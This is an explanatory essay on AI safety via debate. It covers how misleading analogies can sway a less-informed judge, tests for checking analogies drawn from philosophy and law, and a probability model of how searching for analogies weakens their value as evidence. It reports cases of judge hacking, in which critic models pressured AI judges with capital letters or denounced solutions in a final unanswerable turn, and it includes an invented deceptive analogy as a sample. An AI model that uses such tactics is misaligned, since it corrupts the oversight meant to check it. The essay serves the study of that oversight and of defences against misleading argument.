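# Arguments from analogy in AI debate: how they mislead judges and how to guard against them

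## Debate as a way to oversee AI, and what an argument from analogy is

In AI oversight, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less informed judge decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check. Developers already train AI systems partly on human judgments of the systems' output, but those judgments become unreliable when the output contains flaws that people don't notice. In a debate, a second system looks for those flaws.

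An argument from analogy claims that because a disputed case resembles a familiar one, what is true of the familiar case is also true of the disputed one. People argue this way constantly, and a debater has good reason to do so when the judge doesn't know the subject. But a bad analogy can be as vivid as a good one. Whether a debater can win with a vivid but false analogy, and what a judge or protocol designer can do about it, depends first on how the debate works.

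### The rules and the central hope

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks one winner, having been told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Copies of one model play against each other many times, and training reinforces the moves that win. In ordinary use, the finished model answers questions without debating.

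In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, to see whether the right one wins. The truthful debater is then the one assigned the correct answer, and the misleading debater is the one assigned the wrong answer, whatever either of them believes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the weakest point of the previous statement rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons the line of argument, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed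 Hawaii, loses. The judge therefore only has to assess the small point at which the exchange ends, not the whole question.

Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) add in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that skill at refuting has to grow along with skill at arguing. Otherwise, debates would get worse as models got better at arguing.

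There is a mathematical version in which the hope comes true. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let q be the question, x the first debater's statement and y the reply. The first debater can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement x makes the judge say yes whatever the opponent answers. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge working alone could settle only the problems that a fast algorithm can solve directly.

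Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check an answer it couldn't work out alone. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

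The method works because if the total is false, one of the parts must also be wrong, and the opponent can find it. Arguments in ordinary language come with no such guarantee, and errors in an analogy are even harder to locate than in most arguments because the debater may never say which similarity the conclusion depends on.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one truthful and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, while the truthful debater won 88.9% of the debates. The liar could mislead the classifier only by choosing real pixels that gave a false impression, and it did much better when it did not have to name its false digit in advance. Debaters who use misleading analogies often do something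 similar, stating true facts about a familiar case but choosing which ones the judge sees.

### A judge who knows less

Debate is meant for questions that nobody on the human side can answer well, so the judge is expected not to know the answer. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, compares the problem to hiring a physicist and says that paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will result in lazy and incorrect answers.

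To study this now, researchers need a gap between debaters and judge that they can control. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better, for instance by showing the debaters a picture and hiding it from the judge. Barnes and colleagues looked for short, tricky physics problems that attentive judges often got wrong and their debaters reliably got right. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

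Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates an answer that no opponent has attacked. Debate takes more resources, so it has to produce better judgments to be worth using. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy. Debate also gives the judge an opponent who can win by exposing a false analogy, which in a consultancy would go unchallenged unless the judge happened to ask the right question.

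That protection is limited because the opponent still has to persuade the same judge. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting regular errors in the judge's decisions instead of by being right. If the judge makes the same error every time, training teaches debaters to cause it, whereas random errors make training noisier.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which one model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, a second criticised them, and a third judged. The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also used crude tactics to persuade the judge, writing in bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge reject the solution for its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The team had to cap the length of the critic's visible output because accuracy collapsed in early runs without the cap. *Research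 update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes similar experiments in which a critic learned to approve a solution at first and denounce it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

Both cases involve AI judges. Capital letters would probably do little to persuade a careful person, but a good-looking analogy might. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. One of its assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough over the questions people actually judge. If people predictably trust vivid comparisons too much, that assumption fails wherever a debater can find one.

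### The parts of an analogy and what it is for

An argument from analogy has four parts. The source is the familiar case it starts from, and the target is the disputed case. The mapping lists which features of the source correspond to which features of the target. The conclusion carries something known about the source over to the target. Laid out as a scheme:

- The source has features A and B, and also has feature C.
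- The target has features that correspond to A and B.
- So the target has a feature that corresponds to C.

The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, since two things may share A and B but differ in C. The argument also needs a bridging principle, a general rule or causal link by which A and B bring about C in both cases, but debaters often leave it out.

Irving and colleagues argue from analogy when they compare AI debate to the board game Go. They observe that an amateur can watch two professionals play one game and form a fair idea of which is stronger, without being able to assess the individual moves. The source of the analogy is the game of Go, and the target is a debate between AI systems. The players correspond to the debaters, the moves to their statements, and the amateur to the human judge. The conclusion is that the judge can pick the better side without following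 everything. An obvious disanalogy, meaning a difference that weakens the conclusion, is that Go has exact rules for counting the score, while a human judge has no such rules for deciding who argued better.

An analogy can serve as evidence, explanation or decoration. As evidence, it partly supports the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the comparison should become less confident in that conclusion. As explanation, it helps the listener understand a claim that rests on other grounds. Irving and colleagues treat their PSPACE results this way. They call the results "analogies only" and say they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of that class. The theorem shows how a weak judge could in principle supervise strong debaters, and they leave it to experiments to test whether people can do so. An analogy used as decoration, such as calling the other side's case a house of cards,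 gives no reason to believe anything.

A simple way to tell these uses apart is to remove the analogy and see what is left of the argument. The analogy served only as explanation or decoration if the argument is just as strong without it, and as the evidence if nothing is left.

In a live debate, the uses of analogy are hard to tell apart, and a misleading debater exploits this. The debater offers a comparison as an illustration, the judge takes it as proof, and when the opponent attacks it, the debater says it was only an illustration. Barnes and colleagues saw misleading debaters use the same tactic with ambiguous words. The debaters would make a claim with two readings, one true and one useful to their case, and fall back on whichever reading the opponent wasn't challenging at the time.

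Even a truthful debater can be expected to use analogies in debates of this kind, because a sound argument may depend on a concept the judge has never met. Irving and colleagues hope that judges can sometimes check the logic of a step without understanding its terms, much as one can follow "all A are B" without knowing what A and B are. They concede that human reasoning routinely uses complex concepts that nobody can formalise in this way. The debater could teach the judge the concept, but has little room to do so. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues settled on, a debater's main claim and all its supporting claims together had to fit into 250 characters. An analogy saves space by using a concept the judge already has. This prediction is based on debaters' incentives, not on measurements of how often they use analogies. But the incentives apply to both sides, so a flat ban on analogies would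 handicap the truthful debater too.

### The ice cube and the life jacket

In one of the physics questions that Barnes and colleagues used, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same. Suppose the cube consists of 900 grams of ice around a 100-cubic-centimetre air bubble. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the cube displaces 900 grams of water, or 900 cubic centimetres. When the ice melts, the air escapes and the ice becomes 900 grams of water, which exactly fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface.

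Now suppose a misleading debater has to argue that the level rises. The following analogy is an invented example and comes from no recorded debate:

> The bubble holds up the ice the way a life jacket holds up a swimmer. If the jacket comes off, the swimmer sinks deeper and pushes more water aside. Melting lets the bubble out, so the water rises.

That argument is under 200 characters, well within the limit. The source is the swimmer in the life jacket, and the target is the ice with its bubble. The swimmer corresponds to the ice, the jacket to the bubble, and taking off the jacket to the air escaping. The argument sounds right because a swimmer does float lower without a life jacket.

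The argument is wrong because it includes the water displaced by the swimmer's body but leaves out the water displaced by the jacket. Suppose a 70-kilogram swimmer is wearing a 1-kilogram jacket. Floating together, they displace 71 litres of water, which weighs as much as they do. If the jacket is under the surface and displaces 15 of those litres, the swimmer's body displaces the other 56. Without the jacket, a swimmer who still floats sinks deeper and displaces 70 litres, 14 more than before, but the jacket no longer displaces its 15. If the jacket is now lying beside the pool, the total has dropped from 71 litres to 70 and the water level has gone down slightly. If it is floating next to the swimmer, it displaces 1 litre, so the total is still 71 and the level has not changed.

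The ice behaves in the same way. With the bubble below the waterline, the 900 cubic centimetres under water consist of 800 of ice and 100 of air. If the air leaked out while the ice was still solid, the ice would settle lower until 900 cubic centimetres of it were under water, so the total would stay the same.

The invented analogy resembles an argument from one of the real debates, about a version of the puzzle with an iceberg in a full tub. One of Barnes and colleagues' debaters argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" meant the ice alone when the debater defended the increase in displacement, and the ice with its air when the debater defended the spill. The truthful debater could point out the switch, though Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably in so little space. The life jacket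 analogy makes the same switch without an ambiguous noun, because the judge's attention follows the swimmer. Most people have seen or felt how much lower a body floats without a jacket, but hardly anyone has thought to check the pool's water level.

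## How to state an analogy in full and test how strong it is

The life jacket analogy is three short sentences long, so the judge has to fill in most of the argument. Writing out the whole argument is the easiest way to see what the debater skipped.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has produced an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inference. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed that counting similarities doesn't work. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do too. A judge therefore has to make do with a short list of questions, and answering them takes judgment and some knowledge of the source.

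### A procedure for the judge

1. Write out the source, the target, the mapping and the conclusion. Next to the conclusion, write the matching claim about the source.
2. Name the bridging principle by finishing the sentence "This happens in the source because ..."
3. Look for disanalogies that affect the bridging principle, and ignore the others.
4. Look for rival sources. These may be cases that meet the conditions of the bridging principle but turn out differently, or cases that resemble the target and point to another answer.

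A two-column table, which the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced in the 1960s, helps with the writing out. For the life jacket it looks like this:

| Source: the swimmer | Target: the ice |
|---|---|
| The life jacket holds up the swimmer | The air bubble holds up the ice |
| The jacket comes off | The air escapes |
| The swimmer floats lower | The ice floats lower |
| The swimmer's body displaces more water | The ice displaces more water |
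| The water level in the pool rises | The water level around the ice rises |

The debater never stated the last entry in the left-hand column, that the pool rises. The debater goes straight from the swimmer pushing more water aside to the water rising around the ice, and the judge assumes the missing step without noticing. But the earlier arithmetic showed that the pool does not rise. The source lacks the feature that the debater wants to carry over, so the argument fails however similar a swimmer and an ice cube are.

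Even a judge who doesn't know what happens to the pool can see from the table that the debater has given no reason to believe the one claim that matters about the source.

Naming the bridging principle exposes the same mistake. The debater needs something like "when a floating object loses what holds it up and sinks lower, the water level rises." That ignores the water the support used to displace. Floating things displace their own weight of water, so the level depends only on the total weight of the water and whatever floats in it.

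Once the judge knows the true principle, they can sort the disanalogies by whether they matter. It doesn't matter that ice melts and swimmers don't, because melting doesn't change the ice's weight. It also doesn't matter that the bubble is inside the ice while the jacket is outside the swimmer. The jacket's weight does matter a little, because taking the jacket out of the pool lowers the level slightly, whereas the bubble weighs almost nothing. The comparison is quite good, and it leads to the correct answer once the judge has the facts about the pool right.

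A rival source is a pair of logs, one light and one heavy, tied together in a pond. When someone unties them, the heavy log settles lower, as the swimmer does, but hardly anyone would expect the pond to rise. The light log now floats higher and displaces less water. The same is true of a jacket left floating in the pool, which the argument left out.

### Which likenesses count

Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, who study argumentation, published a widely used scheme of this kind in 2008. As Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, sets it out, the argument runs:

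- Case C1 is generally similar to case C2.
- A is true in C1.
- So A is true in C2.

Three critical questions go with it:

- Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that undermine the similarity?
- Is A the right conclusion to draw in C1?
- Is there another case, C3, that is also similar to C1 but calls for a different conclusion?

The life jacket analogy fails when the judge asks whether A is right in C1. A judge can easily skip this question because the debater chose the source for its familiarity. Walton prefers a version of the scheme in which A only has to be a conclusion that the audience would plausibly draw about C1. That version may describe well how analogies persuade, but a judge should keep to the stricter wording, because many people would find it plausible that the pool rises.

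"Generally similar" is the vaguest part of the scheme, and Walton adds a second scheme to deal with it. The judge lists the factors that the two cases share and those they don't, then weighs each by its relevance. In Patrick Hurley's logic textbook, Lucy expects good mileage from a Chevrolet because her friend's Chevrolet gets it. The white paint and padded steering wheel that both cars have don't strengthen her argument, but a turbocharger in only one of them would weaken it. Walton doubts that anyone can put trustworthy numbers on such factors and would have the two sides argue about how important each one is. That suits a debate, but the judge still needs some standard for relevance.

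Hesse's test counts a likeness only if it belongs to what produces the result in the source. It has three conditions: the source and the target must share observable properties, the shared features must be causally connected in the source with the feature to be inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The swimmer and the ice meet the first condition, since both float and both are held up by something full of air. They also meet the third, since the ice lacks nothing essential. The analogy fails the second. Taking off the jacket makes the swimmer float lower, and floating lower makes the swimmer's body displace more water, but this does not affect the level of the pool. A judge who checks the first two steps and assumes that the pool's level changes too will accept the analogy.

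Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, drops the requirement of observable likeness and accepts clear connections other than causal ones, such as mathematical proofs. In his test, the judge starts with the source alone and writes out exactly how the shared features lead to the result there. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. Every feature the explanation relies on is critical, and the analogy fails if the target is known to lack any of them. The life jacket analogy has no prior association, because removing the jacket doesn't raise the pool's water level.

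In Bartha's view, passing his test makes a conclusion worth investigating. It doesn't make the conclusion true, or even probable. The test is therefore less useful to a judge who has to pick a winner than to a scientist choosing what to test next.

### Where the accounts disagree

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as giving light and melting metals. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too, and called for the experiment. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, so Hesse's causal rule would reject the argument. Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as plausible because the properties went together so reliably. A similar disagreement arises in mathematics. Of all rectangles with a given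 perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Hesse's rules exclude this guess because geometry has no causal relations. Bartha would go through the proof about rectangles and check whether each idea in it has a counterpart for boxes. His account handles both cases better than Hesse's, but this is to be expected, since his entry presents them as objections to Hesse.

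The psychologist Dedre Gentner instead graded analogies by how well the whole network of relations in the source matches the network in the target, whatever the relations are about. In Bartha's counterexample, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that Mars might support life. Mars today is cold, as Antarctica is, so it matches better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is more likely to have supported it. The life jacket analogy would also do well on Gentner's measure, since every relation on the swimmer's side of the table has a partner on the ice's side. A misleading analogy can have both surface and structural similarity, so the textbook advice to trust structural similarity over surface similarity is sensible but not sufficient.

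Textbook rules for judging analogies also conflict with each other. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, but John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

A simpler method can rate an analogy too highly. Meinertsen (2015), in *A Method for Evaluation of Arguments from Analogy*, gives students four questions: which two cases does the arguer compare, what properties do they share, what further property does the arguer infer, and what connects it with the shared ones? The student then decides whether the claimed likeness and connection are reasonable. One of his examples is the journalist Michael Kinsley's claim that restricting imports to cut a payments deficit is like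 putting the thermometer in ice water to bring down a fever. Meinertsen accepts the analogy because, he argues, bodies and economies both have a kind of health that nobody can change by manipulating an indicator.

The analogy does worse on Bartha's test. The thermometer trick fails because it changes the reading but not the patient's condition. Import restrictions change what people buy and what firms produce, so they affect the economy itself and lack the feature that makes the trick futile. Kinsley may have been right about trade, but the analogy doesn't show it. A judge who knows little about the subject can too easily answer yes to "is this reasonable?"

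### Predictions and demands for consistency

Analogies about the physical world fail in different ways from analogies about ethics. In *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, Govier separates inductive analogies, which are used to make predictions, from a priori analogies, which are used to argue that similar cases should be treated consistently. It is an inductive analogy to predict, from experiments on rats, how a sweetener will affect people. The experiments must involve real rats, and later observation can show whether the prediction was right.

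Her example of a demand for consistency is Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman with an unwanted pregnancy may end it. The violinist can be invented because the argument is for a decision to treat like cases alike, which no observation could confirm. To attack the argument, a critic has to find a difference between the cases that ought to affect the decision. Walton points out that you did nothing to become connected to the violinist, so the argument covers only pregnancies that the woman had no choice about, such as those caused by rape.

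The answer to the question about the ice is a prediction that anyone with a glass and a freezer can check. A misleading debater can still present the analogy as a demand for consistency, by telling the judge that anyone who admits the swimmer sinks lower must also admit that the water rises. The judge can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second.

Govier would object to part of the procedure above. She warns against treating a bridging principle as a missing premise. If everything with features a, b and c is of type e, the judge can apply that rule directly to the target and no longer needs the analogy. People usually argue from analogy because they don't know the general rule. The philosopher Bruce Waller takes the opposite view. He thinks the violinist analogy only helps people recognise a principle they already hold, that nobody has to sustain a life if they did nothing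 to take on that obligation. Lawyers have a similar dispute about precedents. In *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, Liao (2024) finds the existing replies to Waller's side inadequate and proposes a new one in which the likenesses and the principle both help support the conclusion.

There is a middle position that suits predictions well. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell pointed out that people often know what a result depends on without knowing how. In symbols,

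Q = F(P₁, ..., Pₘ),

where Q is the result, the Ps are the factors that fix it, and F may be unknown. If a used car's price depends only on its make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that agree on all of these have the same price. The conclusion follows with certainty, yet the judge still needs the price of one car to learn the price of the other, so the source isn't redundant. The weakness is that people often don't know every factor, as when researchers test a new drug on animals.

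The bridging principle can also be very narrow. The philosopher John Norton rejects universal schemes and holds that each good analogy is supported by a particular fact about the two cases. Bartha (2020) examines this view in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that the moon has mountains, since mountaintops on Earth catch the light in the same way. He needed only the fact that light and shadow behave alike in both places.

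So a judge can ask for the bridging principle without requiring it to be a universal law. A debater who can't state the principle may still be right, as Govier says. But on a factual question, a judge who doesn't know the subject has very little to check if the principle isn't stated.

### Comparisons between different domains

Figurative analogies compare things from entirely different areas of life. Mill distrusted arguments that rest on such loose similarity, and the philosopher Christoph Lumer classes arguments from analogy in general as fallacies. *When Figurative Analogies Fail* (Kienpointner, 2010) defends figurative analogies as weak arguments that can still be reasonable. It draws on about 100 real examples, mostly from Austrian newspapers and parliamentary debates.

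One analogy came from a fashion designer who attended a celebration for ski racers shortly after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. She said that skiers risk their lives too, just like in Haiti. Kienpointner grants that both groups face a risk of death, but racers accept the danger for money and out of ambition, while most Haitians were too poor to move away. Since every figurative analogy involves large differences, he asks whether they are too great for the conclusion to hold. He is more lenient when the analogy backs up other arguments, or when the speaker only wants to cast doubt on the other side's case.

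Others doubt that these comparisons are arguments from analogy. In *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, Walton and Hyra (2018) find little agreement on what the terms mean. They report that Bart Garssen regards figurative analogies as a way of presenting some other kind of argument, while André Juthe thinks that some are arguments and some aren't.

On factual questions, an analogy between very different domains can still hold. Electricity in a wire and water in a pipe obey laws of the same form: voltage difference equals current times a constant, and pressure difference equals flow rate times a constant. Someone who knows both laws can therefore reason from one system to the other. Skiers and earthquake victims have no such law in common. The analogy depends on a bridging principle that holds in both domains, which is less likely when the domains are far apart.

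Banning figurative analogies would not rule out the misleading life jacket analogy either, because that comparison is literal. Swimmers and ice cubes float by the same law.

### Why an advocate's analogy is weak evidence

Even if an analogy passes every test the judge had time for, how far it should change the judge's mind depends on how the debater found it. Mill treated known similarities as a sample, so if two things agree on nine properties out of ten, there is a 0.9 chance that they agree on the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody draws the properties at random, because advocates pick out similarities and critics pick out differences. In a debate, the advocate also chooses the source.

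A model with invented numbers shows how much that can matter. Say that a source fits an answer if the judge would accept the resulting analogy. Suppose a source drawn at random fits the true answer with probability 0.2 and the false answer with probability 0.1. If someone draws one source at random and it fits an answer, that favours the answer by 2 to 1, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 67%.

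If each debater searches n sources and shows the best one, the chance that a debater finds at least one that fits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single source fits.

| Sources searched | Chance of a fit for the true answer | Chance of a fit for the false answer | Ratio | Judge's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.410 | 1.64 | 62% |
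| 10 | 0.893 | 0.651 | 1.37 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.958 | 1.04 | 51% |

A fitting analogy found by searching 30 sources gives the judge almost no evidence, because the debater was nearly certain to find one whether or not their answer was right. This holds even though the analogy may be word for word the one that a random draw would have produced. If both debaters present a fitting analogy, the two cancel out exactly, because every debate has one truthful and one misleading debater and the chance that both succeed is the same whichever answer is right. A failure to find one would be far more informative. If the two searches are independent and only one debater finds a fitting analogy, the odds are about 36 to 1 in that debater's favour, but this happens in only about 4% of debates.

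The table assumes that each source fits or fails independently of the others. In practice, similar sources tend to fit or fail together. A judge who accepts the life jacket will probably accept armbands and a rubber ring too, so 30 sources may amount to only five independent ones, which makes the ratio 1.64. If all 30 fit or fail together, the ratio is 2 again.

Questions may also differ in how many fitting sources they offer. Suppose no source fits the false answer on half of all questions, and each source fits it with probability 0.2 on the other half. The average is still 0.1, but a search of 30 sources now finds a fit for the false answer only about half the time, and the ratio is again 2. Dependence between sources can also lower the ratio. Suppose the true answer is usually so unfamiliar that no source fits it on four questions out of five, but every source fits it on the fifth. If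 the false answer's sources remain independent, the ratio drops to about 0.2, and a fitting analogy is evidence against the answer it supports.

A stricter test helps a great deal. Suppose that when a judge follows the whole procedure, each source has a 0.05 chance of passing if it supports the true answer and a 0.001 chance if it supports the false one. If each debater searches 30 independent sources, the chance of finding at least one that passes is 0.785 for the true answer and 0.030 for the false one, a ratio of about 27. But an AI debater may be able to search far more than 30. With 3,000 sources each, the ratio falls back to about 1.05, so the judge's test has to get stricter as the debaters get better at searching.

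## What lawyers and judges have learned about competing analogies

Lawyers look for comparisons that favour their side, as AI debaters would. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States decide new disputes partly by comparing them with earlier ones, so they often have to choose between rival analogies. Legal scholars still argue over one such choice, which a New York court made in 1896 in a case about a theft on a steamboat.

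### A floating inn or a sleeping car

On the night of 17 June 1889, Harry Adams travelled from New York to Albany on the steamer Drew. He locked the door of his stateroom, a private cabin, fastened the windows and went to bed, leaving $160 in his clothes. Someone stole the money, apparently by reaching through the window. A jury found that Adams hadn't been careless and that $160 was a reasonable sum to carry for his journey. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.*, Judge O'Brien explained that the only question left for New York's highest court was whether the company had to pay even though nobody had proved it negligent.

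A carrier's liability for a theft from a stateroom depends on whether the stateroom is more like a room at an inn or a berth in a railway sleeping car. The common law treated innkeepers as insurers of their guests' belongings, so an innkeeper had to pay for a theft however careful he had been. But in *Carpenter*, an earlier New York case, a passenger lost money from his sleeping-car berth at night, and the court held that the railroad owed him nothing without some proof of negligence.

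O'Brien began with the reason for the innkeeper's rule, which was that travellers had to place extraordinary trust in innkeepers, who had the opportunity and the temptation to rob them. He then checked whether the same reason applied on the steamboat. A passenger takes a stateroom for the same reasons that a guest takes a room, and the company has the same opportunities for "fraud and plunder." He called the steamer "a floating inn" only after making this comparison.

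O'Brien still had to do what lawyers call distinguishing *Carpenter*, which means showing that the earlier decision didn't settle this dispute because the facts differed in a way that mattered to the reasons behind it. He pointed out that a stateroom has a lock, while a sleeping-car berth is open. A sleeping car is also an optional extra on a journey bought separately from the railroad, whereas the steamboat company takes entire charge of the traveller. Finally, sleeping cars were a modern convenience, and courts had never extended the old rule to them.

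Some of these differences are more persuasive than others. Novelty can't explain much, since O'Brien described the steamers as "modern floating palaces." The lock could support either side. A passenger asleep in an open berth can do less to protect his money than one behind a locked door, so he depends on the company even more. If the innkeeper's rule exists because travellers have to trust their hosts, it seems to fit the berth at least as well as the stateroom. O'Brien thought it obvious that a passenger in an open berth doesn't expect the same security. He may be right, but what passengers expect depends partly on what the law requires companies to provide.

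The decision for Adams rested on the law of common carriers as well as the comparison to an inn. A common carrier is a business that transports the general public, and the company, as one, already had to pay for lost baggage without proof of negligence. That included a reasonable sum of money in a passenger's trunk, and O'Brien saw no good reason to treat money in a passenger's clothes differently. Two earlier New York decisions about steamboats supported the same result. All the judges agreed with O'Brien, and they could have decided the case the same way without the comparison to an inn.

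Judges elsewhere had found the comparison with an inn less compelling. In *The John Brooks*, a federal court in Maine held in 1872 that steamboat owners only had to take reasonable precautions against theft. The passenger in that case had been careless, because he hadn't used both the lock and the bolt on his stateroom door. *Blum v. Southern Pullman Palace Car Co.* shows that a judge faced with two analogies can reject both. A federal court in Tennessee held in that case in 1876 that a sleeping-car company was neither a carrier nor an innkeeper. The company had to keep watch at night and shut out unauthorised people, and it was liable only if it failed to take reasonable care.

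### Whether the analogy does any work

Scholars disagree about what the comparison with an inn contributed. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017), Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman describe the traditional view that a judge first sees that two cases are alike and then decides the second the same way as the first. They also discuss sceptics who think this gets the order wrong, including Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge, and the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin.

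Alexander and Sherwin start from the fact that any two things are alike in some respects. A green hat and a green truck, for example, are both green. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court allowed a man injured by a defective car to sue the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The manufacturer was liable because a carelessly made car is likely to be dangerous. Suppose that a shopper falls ill after eating canned artichokes and wants to sue the canner. The judge has to ask whether carelessly canned food is likely to be dangerous too. Once the judge knows to ask this, comparing artichokes with cars adds nothing. Alexander and Sherwin conclude that analogical reasoning is just ordinary moral, factual and deductive reasoning.

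Posner was blunter in a 2006 review, which the law blog post *Analogies* (2006) quotes. He called reasoning by analogy, as a way for judges to express themselves, "a surface phenomenon." He would have judges look for the policy behind an earlier case. If the differences between the cases don't affect that policy, the earlier decision is a good guide to the new one.

The sceptics also worry that analogies let judges make policy without admitting it. In 1914 the Supreme Court of California held the owner of an elevator to the same high standard of care as a railway. The court discussed the railway cases at length but never explained what makes an elevator like a train. A note in the *Yale Law Journal* the next year supplied the missing reason, that passengers in both have to trust the operator with their lives. Once that reason is stated, people can argue about whether it justifies demanding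 more than ordinary care, which is hard to do when a court only asserts a resemblance.

Lloyd Weinreb takes the opposite position in *Legal Reason*. He regards analogy as reasoning by example, a valid form of reasoning that comes from people's innate capacity to recognise the general in the particular. In his view, a judge with a lawyer's training and experience can see that a stateroom is like a room at an inn without first stating a rule or working out a policy. He wrote the book because other scholars kept judging analogy by the standards of deduction and induction and concluding that it fell short.

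*Adams* gives Weinreb little support, because O'Brien stated the reason for the innkeeper's rule before he drew the comparison. But a written opinion shows how a judge justified a decision, which may not be how he reached it, so O'Brien could have seen the likeness first and looked for the reason afterwards.

In Scott Brewer's account, a judge notices a likeness, proposes a rule that would explain why it matters, and tests the rule against other cases, revising the rule or giving up the likeness if they conflict. In the steamboat case, the judge might first propose that anyone who rents a traveller a place to sleep must insure the traveller's belongings. But that rule would have made the railroad pay in *Carpenter*. Limiting it to private rooms that lock makes it consistent with both decisions. The judge must then justify the limit, or else the rule only describes the two results. Schauer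 and Spellman object that the judge's first impression may still come from an unspoken preference about who should win. Testing helps only if it leaves the judge less freedom than announcing a new rule would.

Cass Sunstein agrees with Brewer that judges can see relevant likenesses directly, but he doesn't want them to look for a general rule unless they have to. He values analogy because it lets people who disagree about theory agree on an outcome. One judge may think steamboat companies should pay for thefts because they can prevent them most cheaply, and another because a company that rents out a locked room has implicitly promised safety. Both can accept that a stateroom is like a room at an inn without settling their disagreement.

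Sherwin doubts the logic of analogical reasoning but defends the practice. In *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (1999), she argues that comparing cases gives judges a lot of data and draws on the work of many judges over time. She also argues that it corrects a tendency to undervalue earlier decisions and keeps legal change gradual. None of these benefits requires analogies to have rational force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on whether analogies have such force.

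### What experts see

Schauer and Spellman offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They agree with the sceptics that an analogy holds only if some principle makes the likeness relevant. But they cite psychological research indicating that people usually reason directly from one case to another without thinking of the principle, much as a chess master may choose a move without reciting the principles of chess.

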